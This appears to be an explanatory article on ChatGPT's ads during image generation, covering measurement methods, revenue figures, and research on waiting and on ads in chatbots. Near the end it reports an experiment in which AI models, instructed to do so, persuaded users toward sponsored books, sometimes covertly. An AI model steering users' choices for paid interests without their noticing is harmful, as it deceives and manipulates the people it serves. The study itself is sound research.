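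Advertisers also send information to OpenAI, using the pixel and the Conversions API to report purchases and sign-ups. In its May announcement of these tools, OpenAI wrote that better signals help it show more relevant ads and improve matching. If a user clicks an ad and buys dog food, OpenAI may therefore learn about the purchase even if the user never mentions it in ChatGPT.

In May, the newsletter The AI Ad Economy cited an Adweek report headlined "OpenAI is Now Sharing Its Users' Data With Advertisers". According to the newsletter, an update to OpenAI's privacy policy had formalized the sharing of purchase data and OpenAI's relationships with marketing partners. OpenAI's promises are narrower than many readers will assume, covering advertisers' access to conversations and the sale of user data but not every exchange of information between OpenAI and the companies it works with. The reported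 sharing therefore does not necessarily contradict them, though it sounds as if it does.

In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, business-sponsored chatbots that users can talk to after clicking an ad. An advertiser sees the messages a user sends it through an ad, but not the user's other chats. Viewing, hiding or clicking an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory. Sharing an ad with ChatGPT to ask about it, however, creates an ordinary conversation, which ChatGPT may refer to later if the user's settings allow it.

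### Outside checks on where ads appear

Advertisers cannot see the conversations, so they cannot tell whether their ads appear in suitable ones. OpenAI's pilots with Integral Ad Science and DoubleVerify are meant to address this.

Integral Ad Science is further along than DoubleVerify. On October 5, Rijo (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot* that a select group of advertisers was already receiving Integral Ad Science's reports. The reports let advertisers compare ChatGPT's ad placements with the company's categories of unsuitable content, judge ChatGPT as a place to advertise, and track placement quality over time. Integral Ad Science plans to offer the reports more widely but gave no date. DoubleVerify's pilot was still in development on October 5, according to Rijo (2026) in *Weight Watchers' ChatGPT Ads CPA ran 15.3% below benchmark, DV says*.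 DoubleVerify already offers a separate tool for measuring results.

The value of these checks depends on how the companies carry them out. On an ordinary website, a verification company can run its own code where the ad appears and examine the page around it, but in ChatGPT the ad is surrounded by a private conversation. Rijo points out that Integral Ad Science has not said whether it gets placement data from OpenAI, runs its own code or takes samples. Relying on OpenAI's data would make the check less independent. The scenarios its chief executive has mentioned sound like staged chats, in which case the results would depend on which chats the testers thought to stage. Tests of image generation would need to include awkward cases such as uploaded family photos.

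Neither pilot seems likely to catch an ad like the one Kaziukėnas saw. Both check suitability, meaning whether a conversation is a safe place for a brand to appear. A pet food ad would pass in a harmless chat that had nothing to do with dogs. Measuring how often ads are irrelevant would require a large sample of image requests and the ads shown with them, including the ads that made sense.

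## What advertisers' measurements and revenue figures show

OpenAI's October 5 announcement included results from three businesses that advertise in ChatGPT. These results concern ChatGPT ads in general, since OpenAI had not yet started testing ads during image generation. Readers could easily mistake them for results from the new format, because OpenAI announced the format in the same post, and trade reports such as Osmundson's *OpenAI To Test Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026) covered it together with the new measurement partners.

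As of early December, neither OpenAI nor any advertiser seems to have published results for image-generation ads. The general results are the nearest substitute.

### Three success stories

The most specific result is for WeightWatchers, whose attributed cost per acquisition on ChatGPT was 15.3% below its "blended paid-search benchmark", according to DV Rockerbox, a measurement service cited in *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*. Cost per acquisition is ad spending divided by the purchases or sign-ups credited to the ads, and paid search means ads on search engines such as Google. If a sign-up through search ads cost WeightWatchers $100, one through ChatGPT would cost $84.70.

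"Blended" presumably means an average over different kinds of search campaigns. If these include ads on searches for the company's own name, the benchmark is fairly hard to beat. People who search for "WeightWatchers" are often about to sign up, so ads shown to them get credit for a lot of cheap sign-ups.

For Dose, a wellness brand, the measurement company WorkMagic reported a statistically significant lift, meaning an increase in purchases caused by the ads, and 67% of the additional purchases came from new customers. "Statistically significant" means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large increase, but with enough data even a 1% rise can be significant. The summary gives neither the size of the lift nor what Dose paid for the ads, so it is impossible to tell whether they made money. If Dose spent $6,000 and gained 60 purchases, for example, each would have cost $100, which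 could be worthwhile if the customers reorder for years but not if they each place one $40 order.

Triple Whale, which makes analytics software for online shops, found that 93% of Portland Leather's visitors from ChatGPT ads were new. This is the weakest of the three results because it counts visitors rather than buyers, and an ad shown to people at random would also bring in mostly new visitors. Analytics software also often recognizes people by their browser or device, so it can count a loyal customer with a new phone as new. It would be more useful to know what share of the new visitors bought a bag, compared with new visitors from the company's other ads.

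OpenAI had published two similar examples in August, without naming the companies. It wrote that one online retailer earned three times its ad spending in sales over 28 days, and that a technology partner reported that more than 80% of the traffic from ChatGPT ads came from new customers.

A threefold return means $3 of sales, not profit, for each $1 spent on ads. If the retailer keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, $1 of ads brings in $1.20, a gain of 20 cents. If it keeps 30 cents, it loses 10 cents on every dollar of ads. Both figures are correct only if the ads caused all of those sales.

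### Credited purchases and added purchases

Attribution is a rule for crediting a purchase to an ad the buyer saw or clicked earlier. For example, a shop might credit an ad with anything a person buys within a month of clicking it. Incrementality refers to the purchases that would not have happened without the ad.

Suppose a shop spends $4,000 on ChatGPT ads, and its attribution rule credits them with 100 purchases, at a cost of $40 each. But 60 of those buyers would have bought from the shop anyway, so the ads added only 40 purchases, at a cost of $100 each. If the shop makes $70 on each purchase before advertising costs, the attribution report shows a profit of $3,000. The shop actually lost $1,200 on the ads, because the 40 added purchases brought in only $2,800.

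This gap matters for the WeightWatchers result, which compares two attributed costs and so doesn't show which ads cost less per added purchase. If the same shop also spent $4,723 on search ads and got 100 credited purchases from them, each would cost $47.23. ChatGPT's $40 is 15.3% lower, the same difference that DV Rockerbox reported. If 50 of the search purchases were added, search would cost $94.46 per added purchase, less than ChatGPT's $100. If only 20 were added, search would cost $236 per added purchase, and ChatGPT's cost would be lower by much more than 15.3%.

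Without an experiment, it is hard to tell how much ads in ChatGPT change what people buy. They could plausibly change more purchases than ads shown on searches for a company's name, because people often ask a chatbot for advice before they have settled on a brand and usually search for a company by name later. But someone who has just discussed running shoes at length with ChatGPT may also be close to buying a pair whatever ad appears.

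Attribution can also credit an ad with too few purchases. Search Engine Land says browser restrictions and ad blockers can interfere with tracking pixels. A shop that sends its records from its own servers avoids part of this problem. Many attribution rules also give an ad no credit when somebody sees it, doesn't click, and buys from the shop a week later.

Leaving views uncredited could matter more for image-generation ads than for standard ones. An ad that helps people imagine using a product may lead them to buy it long after the ad has gone, and users have a reason not to click because the picture they asked for is about to appear. Counting only clicks would leave out any effect on people who looked at the tent by the lake, waited for their image and bought the tent in spring. But counting every view would credit the ad with tents that people were going to buy anyway.

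### How a geographic experiment works

The most reliable way to measure incrementality is to show ads to some people, withhold them from similar people and compare what the two groups buy. Advertisers can't do this person by person in ChatGPT, because OpenAI doesn't tell them who saw an ad, but they can do it by place, using OpenAI's geographic targeting. OpenAI is also exploring geographic experiments with the measurement companies Haus, Measured and WorkMagic.

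A typical experiment goes like this:

1. The advertiser divides a country into regions, such as metropolitan areas, and looks up its past sales in each.
2. It forms two groups of regions whose sales have tended to rise and fall together, and picks at random which group will get the ads.
3. For several weeks, it runs ChatGPT ads in one group only. It keeps its prices and other advertising the same in both.
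4. It uses sales in the group without ads to predict what the other group would have sold without them. Actual sales minus predicted sales gives the added purchases.

Suppose the shop sold 1,000 items in the ad regions and 800 in the comparison regions during the month before the test. During the test month, sales in the comparison regions rise by 5%, to 840, perhaps because the holidays are coming. Without ads, sales in the ad regions would probably have risen by 5% too, to 1,050. They rise to 1,090, so the ads led to an estimated 40 added purchases. If the ads cost $4,000, that is $100 per added purchase.

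The shop can use its customers' delivery addresses to learn where they live, without knowing who saw an ad or what they were discussing with ChatGPT. That location is all the method needs from the shop about its customers. The method also counts purchases by people who saw an ad but never clicked it.

The main weakness of a regional test is noise. Monthly sales of about 1,000 items can easily vary by 30 or more by chance, so this shop could not tell whether 40 extra purchases came from the ads. It would need a test with more purchases or much heavier advertising in the chosen regions. A national brand can afford that, but a small business spending a few hundred dollars a month usually can't and will have to rely on attribution. Local events, such as a competitor opening a store in one of the regions, can also spoil a test.

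WorkMagic is one of OpenAI's partners for geographic experiments, so its result for Dose probably came from such an experiment, although the summary does not describe the method. If it did, then of the three results, Dose's is the best evidence that ChatGPT ads can cause purchases, but it covers only one brand and the size of the lift is unknown.

An advertiser would struggle to run this kind of experiment on image-generation ads alone. Because there is no listed setting for that slot, a business that turned on multi-image ads in Denver but not in Seattle would be testing a mixture of ads below answers and ads shown during image generation. OpenAI could easily isolate image-generation ads by withholding them from a random tenth of eligible users, keeping everything else the same, and letting a measurement company compare purchases between those users and the rest. This would also be much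 more precise than comparing cities.

### Who chose the results

OpenAI chose which cases to publish, but outside companies did the measuring, which is better than OpenAI measuring its own ads. When Ads Manager opened in May, Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* reported that OpenAI had promised third-party measurement but had no partners or exact timeline yet. Digiday described such measurement as a way to counter the perception that a platform is "marking its own homework". At the time, advertisers depended on a pixel that OpenAI created and sent to them.

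By August, OpenAI had more than 50 technology and measurement partners. Attribution services such as Triple Whale and AppsFlyer can compare several advertising platforms under one set of rules, which makes it harder for two platforms to claim credit for the same purchase. But these companies sell to advertisers, and being listed as an OpenAI partner helps them find customers, so they have little reason to provide unfavorable results for an OpenAI announcement. OpenAI would have no reason to publish them either.

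A larger problem is that OpenAI had so many cases to choose from. It had tens of thousands of advertisers by the end of August. Suppose 20,000 of them ran ads that had no effect on sales, and each used a test that wrongly finds a significant lift 2.5% of the time. About 500 would still find one. ChatGPT ads are very unlikely to be that ineffective, but even if they were, OpenAI could find three good results to publish.

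The three results also use three different measures. A typical advertiser would learn more from one measure, such as cost per added purchase, reported for every business that ran a proper experiment, including those with disappointing results.

*ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (MediaPost, 2026) reported that some advertising agencies had been saying on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results from ChatGPT ads, several days before OpenAI announced its August revenue milestone. *OpenAI moves to make ChatGPT Ads more measurable — and more visual* (Scanlon, 2026) presented the October announcement as OpenAI's response to advertisers' complaints. LinkedIn posts are a biased sample, because agencies with disappointing campaigns may want to warn their clients, while those with very good campaigns may keep quiet so that competitors don't bid up the price.

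The growth in OpenAI's ad revenue is some evidence that advertisers find the ads useful, because businesses usually stop buying ads that they believe lose money. This evidence is weaker than it looks because OpenAI was adding countries and advertisers all year, and new advertisers often spend a trial budget before they know whether the ads work. Revenue could grow for quite a while even if many of them left disappointed. Better evidence would be how much the advertisers who started in spring were still spending in autumn, which OpenAI has not published in its announcements.

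### How fast ad revenue is growing

Most of the revenue figures for ChatGPT ads are annualized run rates. An annualized run rate is the revenue a company would bring in over a year if it kept up the pace of a recent period, which could be a quarter, a month or a single day. A shop that sells $1,000 of ice cream on a hot Saturday has a run rate of $365,000 based on that day alone.

| Time in 2026 | Annualized ad revenue | Equivalent per day |
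|---|---|---|
| Late March | $100 million | $0.3 million |
| End of August | $1 billion | $2.7 million |
| Before the holiday shopping period | $2 billion | $5.5 million |
| After Cyber Monday, November 30 | $3 billion | $8.2 million |

An OpenAI spokesperson gave the March figure, according to State of Brand's *OpenAI Just Opened ChatGPT Ads to Everyone* (2026), and the August figure comes from OpenAI's own announcement. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave the two most recent figures at an industry event in early December. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautioned that nobody knows yet whether the $3 billion pace will last. Brands compete hard for ad space around Cyber Monday, one of the busiest days of the year for online shopping, so the $2 billion figure is a better guide to ordinary business. Even by that figure,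 ad revenue doubled in about three months.

Image-generation ads may have contributed to the growth since October, but OpenAI has not reported their revenue separately. Over the same months, it expanded its ads to 26 more countries and made them available to many more businesses, so the overall figures can't show how much image-generation ads brought in.

State of Brand reported that OpenAI had told investors it expected $2.5 billion in ad revenue by the end of 2026. EMARKETER's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT ads a performance marketing boost* describes the same projection as revenue for the year. If OpenAI meant its annualized run rate, it has already passed $2.5 billion, at least for the holidays. It will almost certainly fall short if it meant revenue earned during 2026. That total would be about $0.9 billion, assuming revenue grew steadily between the dates in the table and stays at the $3 billion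 annualized pace through December.

### Ads in OpenAI's finances

OpenAI ended November with total annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion, according to anonymous sources cited by The Wall Street Journal (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Ads would make up 2% of that total at their August rate of $1 billion, 4% at $2 billion, and 6% at the Cyber Monday pace.

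These shares are approximate because OpenAI may not calculate the two run rates in the same way. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the total. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes the total as a mixture of income from active subscriptions and a projection of how much customers will use OpenAI's products.

The total had also been roughly $50 billion two months earlier, and it was about 20% below what OpenAI had expected internally. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that advertising was "scaling rapidly", and the ad figures support this, but the business as a whole was not growing quickly. Reaching the internal target would have taken about $12.5 billion more in annualized revenue, roughly four times what ads brought in even at the Cyber Monday pace.

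The contribution looks even smaller next to OpenAI's losses. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so OpenAI spent about $2.09 for each dollar it took in. Landymore puts the quarter's operating loss at $13.5 billion. Adjusted figures usually leave out some costs, such as pay in company shares, which may explain the difference.

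A run rate of $1 billion is $250 million a quarter, or about 2% of the adjusted loss. Even $3 billion a year would cover only about 7% of that loss, before subtracting what OpenAI spends on selling and serving the ads. For now, ads help pay for free access, as OpenAI says, but fall far short of covering the company's costs.

OpenAI has projected much larger ad revenue, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030, according to State of Brand. The projection assumes that ChatGPT will have 2.75 billion weekly users by then. The 2030 figure would be about $36 a year per weekly user, while today's $2 billion in ad revenue is about $1.70 for each of 1.2 billion weekly users. To reach $100 billion, OpenAI would need more than twice as many users and about 20 times as much ad revenue from each of them.

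OpenAI can raise revenue per user by showing more ads or by charging more for each one. In March, fewer than 20% of eligible users saw an ad on any given day, so OpenAI had plenty of room to show more in its existing ad placements. The wait for an image is a new placement, and perhaps a more valuable one, since the user has little else to look at. The projections give OpenAI a strong reason to keep the format if it works and to look for other waits during which it could show ads.

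### What one ad view earns

OpenAI has not published prices or click-through rates for image-generation ads, but figures for standard ads allow a rough estimate. At $4 a click and a click-through rate of 0.9%, OpenAI would earn an average of 3.6 cents per view ($4 × 0.009).

The $4 is the middle of the $3 to $5 that OpenAI suggests as a starting bid. The actual price is probably a little lower, because the winner of the auction often pays less than its bid. The click-through rate of about 0.91% comes from State of Brand, which cited an Adweek report on what advertisers were seeing in spring. The comparable figure for Google search was roughly 6.4%, seven times as high. People use a search engine to find something to click on, and search ads look much like the results around them. A ChatGPT user who has just read a full answer may have no reason to visit another site.

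The cost per click works out higher under ChatGPT's original pricing. During the first test, the default maximum bid was around $60 per thousand impressions, or 6 cents a view. At a click-through rate of 0.91%, an advertiser that paid the full $60 would have spent about $6.60 per click. According to State of Brand, Awan said that OpenAI began charging by the click to help show that the ads were worth the money and to give advertisers a reason to keep testing.

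The click-through rate for image-generation ads could be higher or lower than 0.9%. Users with nothing to read may pay more attention to four large photos than to a small card below an answer. But they are waiting for an image they want, the ad may disappear before they decide whether to click, and early ads may have had little to do with their request. The table shows what one view would earn under different assumptions.

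| Price per click | 0.3% of views lead to a click | 0.9% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 0.6 cents | 1.8 cents | 4 cents |
| $4 | 1.2 cents | 3.6 cents | 8 cents |
| $5 | 1.5 cents | 4.5 cents | 10 cents |

Total revenue provides a check on the estimate. At 3.6 cents a view, earning $2 billion a year would take about 150 million views a day, or roughly one a week for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. An average that low is possible because many users pay for a plan without ads, live in a country where ads have only just been introduced, or rarely ask about anything an advertiser would want to appear next to. If the average is really three views a week, each view earns closer to 1.2 cents.

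It is harder to say whether the revenue from an ad covers the cost of the image it accompanies. In April 2025, OpenAI began selling access to its image model through its API, a service that lets developers' programs use its models. A square image cost roughly 2, 7 or 19 cents, depending on quality. At those prices, 3.6 cents would have covered a low-quality image or about half of a medium-quality one. OpenAI has since released newer image models, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the present.

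The price OpenAI charges developers for an image may also be well above what the image costs to make, or below it if OpenAI wants to win customers. A free image in ChatGPT could cost OpenAI less than either figure suggests, particularly if free users get simpler images or wait until chips are idle. Some images will come without an ad, so the ads that do appear would have to cover the cost of those images too.

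Ads bring in little money per user. At 3.6 cents a view, someone on the Free plan who makes two images a day and sees an ad with each would bring in about $2.16 a month. A Go subscriber who does the same would bring in that amount on top of the $8 subscription. If the subscriber moves to Plus to avoid ads, OpenAI gains $12 a month in subscription revenue, as much as it would earn from 333 ad views, but it also has to provide Plus's higher limits.

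## What research on waiting shows

An ad shown during image generation runs while the user would be waiting anyway. It can make the wait better or worse, depending partly on how long the wait lasts and what the user would otherwise be looking at.

### How long an image takes

OpenAI reported in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 8, 2026) that it had cut the wait by up to 50% compared with the previous model, Images 2.0, but did not give either model's time in seconds.

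Outside tests give rough wait times. Everypixel's *GPT Image 2.0 Production Benchmark* (2026) put the previous model at 40 to 90 seconds per image in May. Half of that would be 20 to 45 seconds. Moda, a vendor that compares image models, measured a median of 22 seconds for GPT-Image-2.5 Flare, the version of the new model that OpenAI recommends to most developers. The two results are consistent, but neither test timed the Free plan in the ChatGPT app, where people may have to queue. Engadget's *ChatGPT image generation is now faster and better at following tweaks*, about an earlier update, noted that images could take a while at peak times and for people who didn't pay for Plus. A reasonable guess for a Free user is 20 to 45 seconds, and longer when ChatGPT is busy.

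New models have not always shortened the wait. OpenAI said the update that Engadget covered made image generation four times faster. Images 2.0 then added a step in which the model reasons about the request before starting the image. According to TechRadar's *'Not just generating images. It’s thinking'*, this made images take a little longer but improved the results. A future model could easily trade speed for quality again.

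gen-ai.news' *ChatGPT's new ad format fills the image generation loading screen* (2026) argued that the wait is long enough for people to read an ad but too short to feel like a forced ad break. That seems plausible for one picture. But people often revise, and OpenAI promotes the new model as good at long series of edits. Someone who takes six attempts to get a party invitation right waits a bit over two minutes in total at 22 seconds each, and could see six ads.

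### Whether users can still see the progress

Since September, ChatGPT has shown image progress as a percentage, according to the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻, in *AGI时代的第一个生图模型，ChatGPT Images 2.5上线*). The writer was pleased not to have to wonder anymore whether the connection had dropped.

It is unclear whether the percentage stays on the screen when an ad appears. OpenAI describes the ad as separate from the image being created, which could be true either way. Users can tell from the headline Schwartz reported, "Here's an ad while we create your image", that ChatGPT is working, but not how much longer they will wait.

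A 1994 study by Taylor found that delays lower people's opinion of a service largely by making them angry and uncertain. Later work by Lee and colleagues found that signs of progress reduce the uncertainty, while animated displays draw attention away from the wait. A percentage reduces uncertainty, and an ad might distract people from the wait. Showing an ad beside the percentage could make the wait feel shorter, at least for people who don't mind the ad. Replacing the percentage with an ad would bring back some of the uncertainty that OpenAI had just removed.

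### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on waiting for chatbots. Its three studies concern text answers without ads, but the first is about how much the display during a wait can affect people's judgment of the result.

That study uses compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and can vote for the better answer. From March 2026, the site stored answers to save money. When a visitor asked a question that a model had recently answered, the site randomly either requested a new answer or replayed an old one from the same model. New answers streamed, appearing on the screen as the model wrote them. The developers meant the replays to imitate this, but their code cut the pauses short, so the median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a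 new answer.

Visitors usually preferred new answers to replays, which won 22% of the 474 votes that picked a winner between the two. Chen and colleagues also found 265 texts that had received such votes both when they streamed and when they appeared all at once. These texts won 57% of the votes when they streamed and 29% when they appeared at once. The site's designers had expected the opposite, thinking that people might see faster answers as more reliable.

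When a text was replayed with its wording unchanged, voters were 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. They didn't complain about the display when explaining their choices.

If something similar happens with images, people who dislike an ad during the wait may think less of the picture. OpenAI reported in March that users rarely dismissed ads, but the dismissal rate would not show this effect, because a user who finds the picture a bit disappointing has no reason to press "Hide ad".

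How much of this applies to images depends on why streaming helps, which Chen and colleagues could not determine. People may give an answer credit for the work they watched. That could apply to images too, and an ad that hides the progress display would remove some of the visible work. Alternatively, text may be easier to follow when it arrives at a readable pace. People don't read images in sequence, so in that case we could infer very little about images from the result.

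### What slow answers cost

The second study is about what happens when streamed answers take longer. It covers 324,029 conversations on compar:IA. The median answer took 20 seconds, which is close to the wait for an image.

Slow answers are often answers to hard questions, so comparing them directly with fast ones would be misleading. Chen and colleagues first compared each answer's time with the usual time for that model and length of text. They then used congestion, which slows a model's answers for everyone on busy days, whatever they ask. Differences in behavior on those days are therefore more likely to come from the wait itself.

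Slower answers did not win more votes, which counts against the idea that people take a long wait as a sign of careful work. However, each doubling of the wait for the first answers lowered the chance that the visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from 23.1%. Most of the loss came from the longest waits:

| Conversations, from fastest to slowest | Median wait | Follow-up questions, compared with the fastest tenth |
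|---|---|---|
| First eight tenths | 10 to 40 seconds | Less than half a point different |
| Ninth tenth | 55 seconds | 0.9 points lower |
| Slowest tenth | 111 seconds | 3.6 points lower |

An image that takes 22 seconds would fall in the flat part of this table. The 40 to 90 seconds that Everypixel measured for the previous model would reach the part where people start to give up. The comparison is loose because the table groups answers by how slow they were for their kind, not by seconds alone, and compar:IA visitors had text to read for much of their wait.

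The third study covers 4.4 million ChatGPT replies in WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who let researchers record them anonymously in exchange for free access. These users were chatting with one model for their own purposes, and the median reply took only 6 seconds. When congestion made the wait roughly 2.7 times as long, their chance of sending another message fell by 1.8 percentage points, from an average of 39.2%. Most of that drop occurred between the fastest tenth of replies and the next-fastest tenth.

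The congestion result came mainly from GPT-3.5, an old model, and from later replies in a conversation. For GPT-4-class models, Chen and colleagues found no clear effect of congestion. Waiting therefore probably does some harm, but the amount varies with the setting and is fairly small except when waits are very long.

A drop in follow-up messages is also hard to interpret. Some people stop because the answer was good enough. With images, a follow-up is often a request to fix something, so fewer of them could even be a good sign.

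### Showing the work

The idea that people value work they can see goes back to a 2011 paper by Ryan Buell and Michael Norton, who called it the labor illusion. They built simulated travel and dating websites that displayed their work to some users during the wait, such as by listing the airlines being searched. According to Chen and colleagues, these users valued the service more than users who received identical results immediately.

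Users valued the service more when the site showed them its search, but actually searching more airlines did not have this effect. The delay itself did not help either. Buell and Norton displayed the same work over waits of 10 to 60 seconds, a range that includes most image waits. Users rated the service higher with the display than without it at every wait length, though their ratings tended to fall as the wait grew.

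ChatGPT could do something similar with images by showing a rough sketch that gets sharper, or by listing what it is working on, such as the lighting or the lettering. An ad for garden chairs shows users none of this work. If anything, it reminds them that the company is earning money while they wait, though some may find that fair for a free picture.

One laboratory result favors a delay, and Chen and colleagues contrast it with their own. Tan and colleagues varied the time before the first word of a chatbot's answer. People rated answers that began after 2 seconds as less thoughtful than those that began after 9 or 20 seconds, with no difference between 9 and 20. Images already take longer than 9 seconds, so even if the result applies to them, a longer wait would probably not make ChatGPT seem more thoughtful.

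### Idle time and attention

The case for the format is that the ad adds no delay and helps pay for the image. An ad before an online video makes people wait longer, so they can reasonably blame it for the delay. Findings about annoyance with those ads would therefore apply only in part to ads shown during image generation.

People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI. At 22 seconds each, that is about 18 million hours of waiting a week. Only part of that time can carry ads, because the total includes images made by paying subscribers and in other companies' apps, but it would still appeal to an advertising business.

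Some evidence suggests that people will do something else on the screen while they wait. On compar:IA, where visitors compare two AI answers, they gave more thumbs-up to the answer they could already read when the other one was slow. The result suggests that people have attention to spare during a wait, but these visitors had asked for the answer they were reading, so it doesn't suggest that people want to look at ads.

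The objection is that users may already be using those 22 seconds to think about what to change next, reread the request or rest their eyes. Many also switch to another tab, in which case the ad neither bothers them nor benefits the advertiser. The ad is most effective with people who keep looking at the screen, but they are also the people whose thinking it can interrupt. An interruption is worse for someone designing a poster, who has to remember what was wrong with the last version, than for someone who typed "cat in a top hat" for fun.

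OpenAI could run a fairly inexpensive experiment to find out how much more. It could randomly assign eligible users to see the percentage alone, the ad alone, or both, then compare how many leave before the picture arrives, how many ask for another, and how they rate the picture. A short survey the next day would show whether users remember the brand or were annoyed by the ad. It would be important to ask about the picture before mentioning the ad, given how voters on compar:IA explained their choices.

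### A reason to keep waits long

A more worrying objection is that OpenAI may be slower to eliminate long waits for images now that it earns money from showing ads during them. Before October, those waits were only a problem for the company.

The cost of slow replies should discourage this, since people who stop making pictures also stop seeing ads. But the numbers from compar:IA suggest that the discouragement is weak. Let a be the chance that someone continues after the first answer and b the chance that they continue after each later one. If b stays the same throughout, the average number of answers in a conversation is

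1 + a ÷ (1 − b).

On compar:IA, a was 23.1% and b was 51.2%, which gives an average of 1.47 answers per conversation. Doubling every wait would lower a by about 1.3 points and b by about 2.6, reducing the average to 1.42, a drop of roughly 3%. If the same were true of images and each image came with one ad, doubling the wait would increase ad income from the conversation as long as each ad earned a little over 3% more. For an advertiser who pays by the click, the click-through rate would have to rise from 0.9% to about 0.93%. Giving people twice as long to look at an ad could plausibly raise it that much.

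This is a crude calculation. When Chen and colleagues rely only on congestion, their estimate for later answers is smaller and much less certain, and the smaller estimate would make the discouragement even weaker. But the calculation may also understate the effect, because it leaves out people who get fed up and move to a rival chatbot. Slower answers on compar:IA had no clear effect on whether visitors returned within a week, but few of them depended on the site as some people depend on ChatGPT.

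There are better reasons to doubt that OpenAI will slow down image generation. If an advertiser pays by the impression, a 40-second view normally earns no more than a 20-second one. Faster generation can also let OpenAI show more ads. The Free plan limits how many images people can make. If a new model needs half the chip time per image, OpenAI can make twice as many images on the same chips, raise the limit and show up to twice as many ads, which would easily outweigh a 3% effect.

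But this applies only to time that the chips spend working. A request waiting in a queue uses almost no computing power, and neither would a finished picture that OpenAI held back for a few seconds. Holding pictures back would be a scandal if anybody found out, while tolerating a queue is much easier to defend because somebody has to wait when chips are scarce. The more likely danger is therefore that OpenAI puts less effort into shortening the queue on Free and Go than it would have without the ads.

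OpenAI's record on wait times is good so far. It cut the wait by up to half four weeks before it announced the ad format, and it would probably not have done that if it wanted more time for ads. However, OpenAI must have started work on the faster model well before it had any income from these ads, so wait times over the next year will be more informative.

OpenAI has also promised not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. In June, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, said that OpenAI wanted its ad business to be measured by whether ads help people get things done, according to the trade publication AdExchanger. Deliberately prolonging a wait would clearly go against the spirit of that promise. The promise's wording fits less well if a team neglects the queue because the ads are doing well, since the team would be optimizing for revenue and the extra minutes in ChatGPT would be a side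 effect. The other half of the same principle, which puts trust ahead of revenue, covers that case better.

Outsiders can check some of this by timing image requests. Ads appear with only some images, so a Free user could send the same request many times at similar hours and compare the waits with and without an ad. If the images with ads regularly took longer, OpenAI would need to explain why. This test would not detect a queue that is slow for everyone on the Free plan. Detecting that would require timing the same requests on Free and Plus for several months to see whether the gap grows. Even a growing gap would be ambiguous, because free users already waited longer than Plus subscribers before ads were introduced, and slow images already gave them a reason to upgrade.

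## What studies and surveys say about ads in chatbots

Ads in chatbots can be blended or separate. A blended ad is part of the answer. For example, when someone asks for dinner ideas, the chatbot might recommend a pasta sauce because the brand has paid. A separate ad appears outside the answer with its own label, such as an ad for an enchilada kit below a list of potluck tips. The ads ChatGPT shows while generating images are separate, but most research is about blended ads, so alarming findings about ads in chatbots are often a poor guide to what ChatGPT users see.

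In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) compared companies' official documents with academic proposals. They found that the major services mostly kept ads visibly apart from answers, while researchers were designing auctions for ad space inside the answers.

| Service | Ads and shopping features in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labeled ads below answers on Free and Go |
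| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with an explanation of how they relate to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some countries, within the AI summary |
| Meta AI | No disclosed paid placement in chats, but Meta may use chats to choose ads on its platforms |
| Perplexity | Product listings that advertisers cannot pay to appear in |
| Claude | No ads |

Qiu and Mei write that a blended ad in a generated image would be a recognizable product or logo in the scene. For example, someone who asks for a picture of a picnic might get one with a particular brand of soda on the blanket. OpenAI does not offer such ads, and its promise of answer independence should rule them out.

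### When the chatbot does the selling

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) report an experiment on blended ads. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book, which the participants expected to receive, from a catalog of about 5,500. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest chatted with one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2.

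| How the sponsored books were promoted | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade unnoticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

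The detection score is the average share of correct answers when participants named the books they thought the system had favored. Anyone who noticed no favoritism scored zero.

Moving sponsored books to the front did little to raise the share of people who chose one above the roughly 20% expected by chance. Persuasion by the models did raise it. The models praised the sponsored books, but their flat or cautionary descriptions of the other books best predicted a sponsored choice.

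The labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result may not apply to ads shown during image generation. In the experiment, the chatbot recommended the labeled books in its own words, so a reader could notice the label and still believe the recommendation. In an image-generation ad, the advertiser supplies the pictures and the text, and ChatGPT does not recommend the product.

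The closest match in the experiment is therefore the chatbot with neutral descriptions, which had only a small effect. Even that match is not very close, because those books had no labels and the participants were there to choose a book, while someone waiting for a picture usually isn't shopping.

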